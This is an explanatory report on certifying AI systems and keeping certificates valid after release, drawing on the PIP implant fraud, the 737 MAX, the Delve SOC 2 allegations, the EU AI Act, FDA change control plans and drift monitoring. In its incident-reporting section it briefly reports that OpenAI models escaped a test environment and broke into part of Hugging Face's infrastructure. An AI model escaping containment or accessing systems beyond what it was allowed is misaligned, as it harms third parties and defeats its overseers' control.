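The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) told its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, that it filled its breast implants with an approved medical gel. In fact, it filled most of them with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

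TÜV Rheinland had to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design file and make periodic inspections. EU law allowed unannounced visits and implant testing but required neither. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and the paperwork for it. The process the auditors saw was well documented, but PIP didn't use it for most of its implants.

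Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

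The national courts then ruled differently. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021. A certifier that can't predict whether it will have to pay has a weaker reason to be careful, and a victim may wait more than a decade for a ruling.

EU medical device rules, revised in 2017, require notified bodies to make at least one surprise audit every five years and test samples of the product. Annex VII of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires periodic audits but does not mention surprise visits. An AI provider could repeat PIP's trick by giving the assessor a careful version of its software and selling customers a cheaper one. The assessor could guard against this by buying the product as an ordinary customer and comparing its answers with those of the certified version.

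### What the regulator didn't learn about the 737 MAX

TÜV Rheinland was a separate company from PIP, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to do part of its certification work. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to a unit within Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the FAA had also delegated approval of MCAS, the software involved in both of the aircraft's fatal crashes.

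MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In Boeing's early design it worked only at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set it off repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

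Several important facts had failed to reach the officials who needed them:

- **The stronger version.** Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents that detailed the 2016 change. FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.
- **The slow reaction.** In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. A US House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had withheld this from the FAA.
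- **The training.** In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn. The manuals therefore did not mention MCAS. A jury acquitted the only one of the two whom prosecutors charged.

Delegation makes some sense, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA's did. But a regulator that delegates work still needs a reliable way to learn about changes made afterwards. A notified body that relies on an AI provider's own tests also risks missing such changes. If the provider later lets an agent delete files as well as read them, the old tests will have covered only a less dangerous version of the product.

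### The allegations against Delve

Software companies, including AI start-ups, often buy a *SOC 2 report* because business customers ask for one. In it, an accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls over its customers' data. Compliance platforms sell software that collects the evidence for the report, and some also introduce clients to an accountant. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes platforms that promise results within weeks or hours. The accountants it quotes worry that such promises push accounting firms to cut corners, though many of these accountants also compete with the cheap firms.

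In March 2026 deepdelver, an anonymous author who claimed to work for a customer of one such platform, Delve, accused it of faking compliance. *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) alleged that the company supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any audit. Audit firms then allegedly signed the reports without checking. If this is true, hundreds of companies may be relying on worthless reports, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

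The accusation rests mainly on a leaked set of 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. The same sentence about device security appears in 493 of them. 259 of the reports covered how controls worked over a period, and all 259 state that the client's deletion of former customers' data was not tested because no customer had left. Even if each client had a 99% chance of losing no customers in the period, the chance that none of the 259 lost any would be only about 7%. With a 95% chance each, it would be about 1 in 600,000.

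Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company said that it issues no reports, and that independent auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. It also said that auditors supply the templates, and that similar wording is normal because clients adopt the same standard controls. It described the prepared minutes as starting points for clients to edit.

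Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, conceded more in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard, and that it was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free re-audits and halting any automation that interacts with audits. Kaushik also blamed a targeted cyberattack and a smear campaign that took data out of context.

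Standard controls can explain why the reports list the same tests, but not why the tests all had the same results. Delve's argument about drafts is stronger, because an auditor could replace a placeholder conclusion after doing the work. deepdelver replies that the final reports match the drafts except for a signature. The auditors' working papers would show whether they did any tests. The alleged theft matters little here, because Kaushik confirms that the leaked spreadsheet was Delve's.

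The AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States, has since told accountants who inspect other firms' work to examine SOC 2 reports more closely. Reading a single file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). An inspector who sees warning signs, such as an implausibly short timetable, may respond by comparing about five of the firm's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients breach professional standards. A buyer who has two reports from the same audit firm can make this comparison in an afternoon. But even an honest SOC 2 report concerns data controls and is not evidence that an AI system gives good answers.

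### How far these lessons carry over to AI

The Gujarat engineers measured smoke and wastewater by the same methods as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings suggested a false report. AI assessors have few agreed methods. One assessor could test the application-ranking software on old applications and get 93%, while another could include applications listing the new electricians' qualification and get 71%. Both would be honest, so an authority would find it hard to prove that the first was lenient.

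However, software is easier to recheck than a chimney. If an assessor keeps the exact version, the test data and the settings, someone else can repeat the test months later, allowing for any randomness in the system's answers. This would expose invented results. The second assessor could also add new cases, which might show that the original test was weak.

Random assignment needs enough competent assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only two notified bodies could assess emotion recognition, an authority would hesitate to suspend either. But when assessors are scarce, a body with a long waiting list has less reason to fear losing a client. The pressure to keep clients will probably be stronger for voluntary AI certificates, since many firms can offer them and compete on price and speed, as they do for SOC 2.

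Edelman's selection effect also applies mainly to voluntary certificates. When the law makes every provider of a type of system use a notified body, dubious companies are no more likely to apply than careful ones. Companies can still choose the most lenient body, but the AI Act requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder to try a second body quietly after failing with the first.

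Honest reports are also of little use unless an authority acts on them. Gujarat's regulator sometimes cut off a plant's water or electricity, so the dirtiest plants had a reason to clean up. New York's agency, which found one violation where state auditors found 17 potential ones, gave employers little reason to fix their software.

The case for changing how AI assessors are hired is strong enough to justify a trial. A provider could pay its fee into a central fund, and an authority could pick an assessor at random from those with the right expertise. A second assessor would then repeat a sample of the tests. Good audits would cost more, as they did in Gujarat, where the new fee was nearly double what plants had been paying. If authorities won't change how assessors are hired, they could start with random repeat checks and publish each assessor's results. This would be cheaper, but the Gujarat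 experiment did not test repeat checks on their own.

### A checklist for reading a certificate

A buyer can check the date of any AI certificate and the product version it covers. The date matters especially for detailed certificates, which tend to go out of date sooner, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit noted. If the seller can't identify the certified version, the buyer should assume that the certificate belongs to a different product.

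| Check | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Object | Did the assessor examine the product or the company's management system? |
| Version | Is the certified version the one on sale? |
| Scope | Does the certificate cover the buyer's use, users and location? |
| Standard | Which standard and edition did the assessor use? Does it set a pass mark, and if not, who chose it? |
| Assessor | Is the assessor accredited for this standard? Who chose and paid it? Does it have enough staff for the number of certificates it issues? |
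| Access | Did the assessor see only documents, or also the running system, the data and the staff? Which tests did it run itself? |
| Date | When did the assessment take place, what period did it cover and when does the certificate expire? |
| Exclusions | Which groups, conditions or functions did the assessor leave out, and which faults did it accept? |

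## Keeping a certificate valid after release

An assessor examines one version of a system at one point in time. The certificate may then stay on the seller's website for three years, while the seller releases dozens of updates and customers find new uses for the product. The application-ranking software became unreliable for electricians within a year, although nobody had changed the code.

### Three causes of change

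| Cause | Example | Who could notice first |
|---|---|---|
| The provider alters the system | It retrains the ranking software on last year's applications | The provider |
| The supplier of an underlying model alters it | The language model that reads the CVs changes to a newer version | The supplier |
| The users or surroundings change | The country replaces its electricians' qualification | Employers and applicants |

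A provider that accesses a language model over the internet may not control when the model changes. The amended Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The article doesn't mention advance notice of updates, so the provider should write into the contract how long the current version will stay available and how much time it will have to repeat its tests before a switch.

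Changes in a system's surroundings are harder to notice because they come without a release note. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one company's software estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another company's software uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first company retrains its software on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ward software may now perform worse because its maker validated it on the old estimates, yet both certificates could still be formally valid.

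### The AI Act's test for a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change after release is a *substantial modification* if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

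The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the current customer will use it. Anyone who makes such a change, including an employer, takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr notes that, under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a company does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

The AI Act is unclear about when a change counts as a substantial modification. Recital 128 refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, but the definition in Article 3(23) requires that compliance *is* affected. A provider that replaces the operating system and finds no difference in its tests could reach opposite conclusions from the two texts. The article should prevail because a recital isn't binding.

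Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys software to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos, the change is probably substantial. Several smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications.
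- It lowers the shortlist cut-off through the settings menu.
- The vendor switches to a newer language model, which makes the rankings noticeably more or less accurate.

In each case, the answer depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated. Schnurr wants the Commission's AI Office to publish criteria and lists of examples in the guidelines it is preparing. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in which criteria the AI Office chooses.

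The Act allows planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release, for example from users' feedback. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as a substantial modification. This is sensible, because a system that learns daily would otherwise need a new assessment every day.

The exception also gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. A plan worded as "we may retrain the model to improve its accuracy" would cover almost any change. Recruitment software goes through internal control, so no outside body has to approve the plan before the provider relies on it.

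The test also applies only when someone changes the system. The new electricians' qualification changed neither the software nor its intended purpose, so it would not have triggered a new assessment.

### Change control plans in American medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does review such plans in advance. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

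- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. They must keep the device within its intended use.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against stated criteria, and release the update to users.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

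For example, a plan for a hypothetical tool that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might let the manufacturer retrain it twice a year on X-rays from more hospitals and from two named scanners. The manufacturer keeps a separate test set of 600 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 90% for *sensitivity*, the share of collapsed lungs that the tool finds, and at least 85% for *specificity*, the share of X-rays without one that it correctly clears.

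| Proposed change | Test result | What the manufacturer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on X-rays from ten more hospitals | Finds 564 of 600 (94%, interval 92% to 96%) and clears 880 of 1,000 (88%, interval 86% to 90%) | Release it and keep a record |
| Retrain for one of the named scanners | Finds 552 of 600 (92%, interval from 89.6%) | Keep the old version on sale |
| Detect broken ribs as well | Irrelevant | Apply to the FDA again, because this is a new use |

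The scanner update fails even though it scores above 90%. The plan should limit how often the manufacturer may retry on the same 600 X-rays.

The pass marks should also stay fixed. If the plan only required each update's sensitivity to be no more than two percentage points below the previous version's, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the version the FDA authorised prevents this.

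An AI provider in Europe could copy this structure for its technical documentation. A notified body or a market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products already on sale) could then see whether an update stayed within the plan. But a change control plan covers only updates, so the manufacturer has to monitor the tool to discover other changes, such as hospitals starting to use it on much sicker patients.

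### Monitoring plans and incident reports

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring throughout a high-risk system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* web page, the provider must also analyse the system's interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The maker of the hospital's ward software needs to do this. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, so providers of systems used by police may lack evidence about the most serious mistakes.

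A provider must also report *serious incidents*. Under the Act, these are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance lists a significant drop in accuracy as an example of a malfunction. But a malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The ranking software's failure would probably qualify only if it amounted to unlawful discrimination, for example because most people with the new qualification were women. Otherwise, no one would have to report the failure, even though hundreds of electricians could lose a chance of a job.

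The European Commission's *Article 73* web page sets out the procedure:

1. The deadline, normally 15 days, runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first.
2. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action.
3. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. In practice, it should save a copy of the faulty version before fixing it.
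4. The authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

Deployers are often the first to learn of an incident, and they have to tell the provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that, under the draft guidance, the reporting duty passes to the deployer if the provider does not respond within 24 hours. Deployers should therefore identify a contact at the provider before an incident occurs.

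The European Commission (2025) published this draft guidance in September 2025, nearly two months after the Act's deadline for it. The accompanying form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident occurred, when it was detected and when the manufacturer realised it was reportable. A long gap between these dates, such as four months between an incident and its detection, could reveal weak monitoring even when the provider meets the legal deadline for reporting.

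Most of the official templates for the period after release are unfinished.

| Template | Who will use it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring plan | Providers of high-risk systems | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Serious-incident report, high-risk systems | The same providers | Draft |
| Serious-incident report, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Published |
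| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Certain deployers of Annex III systems | Draft, open for comments until 15 January 2027 |

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the high-risk incident guidance as a draft on its web page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The monitoring template is due only three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems, so providers will have to design their data collection without it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that deployers will have to use the fundamental-rights template once it is final and update their assessment if relevant facts change.

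The Commission already receives incident reports about the most capable general-purpose models and has published a separate template for them, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. OpenAI told the AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law may not require companies to report similar incidents in future. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents, including how they had changed their safety practices.

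Security incidents have a much shorter deadline. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected products have had to send a warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident or a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). An AI company covered by these rules may already have to report a break-in, but not yet a fault that hides suitable job applicants.

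### A monthly drift check

*Drift* is a change in how well a system performs as its inputs or surroundings change. A provider can look for it by comparing each month's error rate with the normal rate.

Suppose recruiters reliably identify 400 suitable applicants every month. The ranking software normally ranks 28 of them, or 7%, in the bottom half. This number varies by chance, so the provider sets an alarm to go off only when it exceeds 40, or 10%.

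| True share of suitable applicants missed | Expected number | Chance of an alarm in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (no change) | 28 | 1% |
| 10% | 40 | 46% |
| 12% | 48 | 88% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% a month gives an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A lower limit would detect drift sooner but waste more of the staff's time on false alarms. This trade-off is harder for smaller employers. With 50 suitable applicants a month and the same 10% limit, the false-alarm rate is about 14% a month, so a healthy system would probably set off at least one alarm a year.

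An average can also hide the fault when it affects only one trade. If 40 of the 400 applicants are electricians and the software misses 29% of them, as in the example with the new qualification, the overall share of applicants missed rises only to 9.2%, and the alarm would go off in about one month in four. A separate alarm set to go off at eight or more missed electricians would do so in more than nine months out of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. But ten trades of that size would need ten alarms, which together would produce a false alarm in about 6% of months.

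These figures all depend on the provider learning which applicants were suitable. This *ground truth* is often late or missing. If employers judge suitability only after a six-month probation period, a rise from 7% to 12% means that 120 more suitable people are hidden before the first results arrive.

If recruiters read only the top half, their records show no errors. If they also read a random tenth of the bottom half, they would find about three of the 28 missed applicants in a normal month. An alarm that went off when this count reached eight would give a false alarm in just under 1% of normal months. If the software started to miss 12%, that alarm would go off in about 11% of months, compared with 88% when the recruiters' judgements are complete.

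The provider can get an earlier warning by monitoring the inputs. Counting applications with an unfamiliar qualification doesn't require judging who is suitable, and the count would have jumped in the first month. A change in the inputs doesn't prove that the software is making more mistakes, but it shows the provider where to look.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have had this problem for years. Hundreds of them used a model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, to warn staff about patients at risk of *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

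The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

The study covered a single hospital system, and some of the difference may reflect how the researchers defined the start of sepsis. A buyer still had good reason to want a local test. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, so neither the 2021 results nor a certificate issued before the revision is good evidence of how the current version performs.

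The conditions in which the model was used also changed. In April 2020 the same hospital switched the alerts off because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and caused spurious warnings (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). A separate study of 24 American hospitals found that the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% as the pandemic began. That rise alone isn't evidence that the model had become worse, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

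Patient records also don't always show whether a sepsis alert was correct. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, a useful warning is recorded as a false alarm.

### Recalls of authorised AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) studied 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of them, or about 6%, to 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

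That timing partly reflects the age of the devices. The FDA had authorised many of them recently, so there had been no time for later recalls. Still, a yearly inspection would have come too late to prevent a large share of the recorded recalls.

Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or patient data, and devices without it had more recalls. This is consistent with validation finding faults before customers do, but doesn't prove it. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may sell more units and receive more complaints, which would make faults in their devices more likely to be found. A recall can also mean a software correction rather than the removal of a device from hospitals.

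A second study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), counted 43 recalled devices among 903. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for only 56% of the 903. Both studies found few recalls, but this is weak evidence that the other devices work well, because a hospital that never checks a device's answers won't find errors to report.

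### Waymo leaves the freeway

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

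Waymo's good injury record was a weak defence because it covers only crashes on surface streets. A robotaxi that drives into a closed road may kill a construction worker, even if it has done so before without hitting anything. California was right to treat the behaviour as evidence before anyone was hurt, just as airlines investigate near misses.

The state withdrew permission only for the conditions in which the fault appeared. A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets. Certificates for other AI systems could work the same way. When the ranking software failed on the new qualification, a certifier could have suspended its certificate for electricians and left employers free to use the software for plumbers.

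Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of them still without a fix. A recall notice without a fix warns people about a fault, but the cars are no safer until the company changes the software or restricts where they drive.

### Continuous certification or periodic renewal

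A certifier can keep a certificate current by returning at intervals, as in the yearly surveillance visits under ISO/IEC 42001, or by receiving evidence continuously. With yearly visits, a fault that appears at a random time is present for six months on average before the next visit, and the auditor may still miss it. Continuous certification could shorten this delay to days for faults that an automated test can detect.

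It costs more, but computing is not the main reason. The figures below are for an invented example in which a certifier charges €1,500 a day and an employer pays recruiters €40 an hour.

| Activity | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| One four-day surveillance visit | €6,000 |
| Half a day to run and review a fixed test after each of 26 updates | €19,500 |
| Recruiters' time to judge 1,000 new applications a month, at five minutes each | €40,000 |

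The recruiters' judgements cost the most, and they are the only item that would measure how the software treats current applicants. A provider that cut them to save money would still appear to test continuously, but it would be testing each new version on old applications.

Continuous certification also requires deciding who sees the data. Job applications and medical records are private, and a provider may not want a certifier to see every error its product makes. For the ranking software, the employer could judge the applications itself and send the certifier only monthly counts. The certifier would then visit without warning and check a random sample of the judgements, since an employer that likes the product might report too few errors. Counts for very small groups need extra care, because if a report lists one suitable applicant over 60 in a small town, her neighbours could work out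 who she is.

An important advantage of periodic renewal is that a returning auditor can question what an automated check measures. The check covers only what someone chose to measure, and it can report good results for years after that measure has stopped being useful. For a product that changes once a year and can do little harm, a yearly visit is probably enough.

For a system with frequent updates or serious consequences, the certifier should combine the two. It would repeat the fixed tests after each update, collect monthly counts from customers and suspend the affected use if an alarm proves justified. It would also review the tests themselves every year. Customers need a public register that lists the certified version and any suspended uses, because the certificate they downloaded at purchase won't show later changes.
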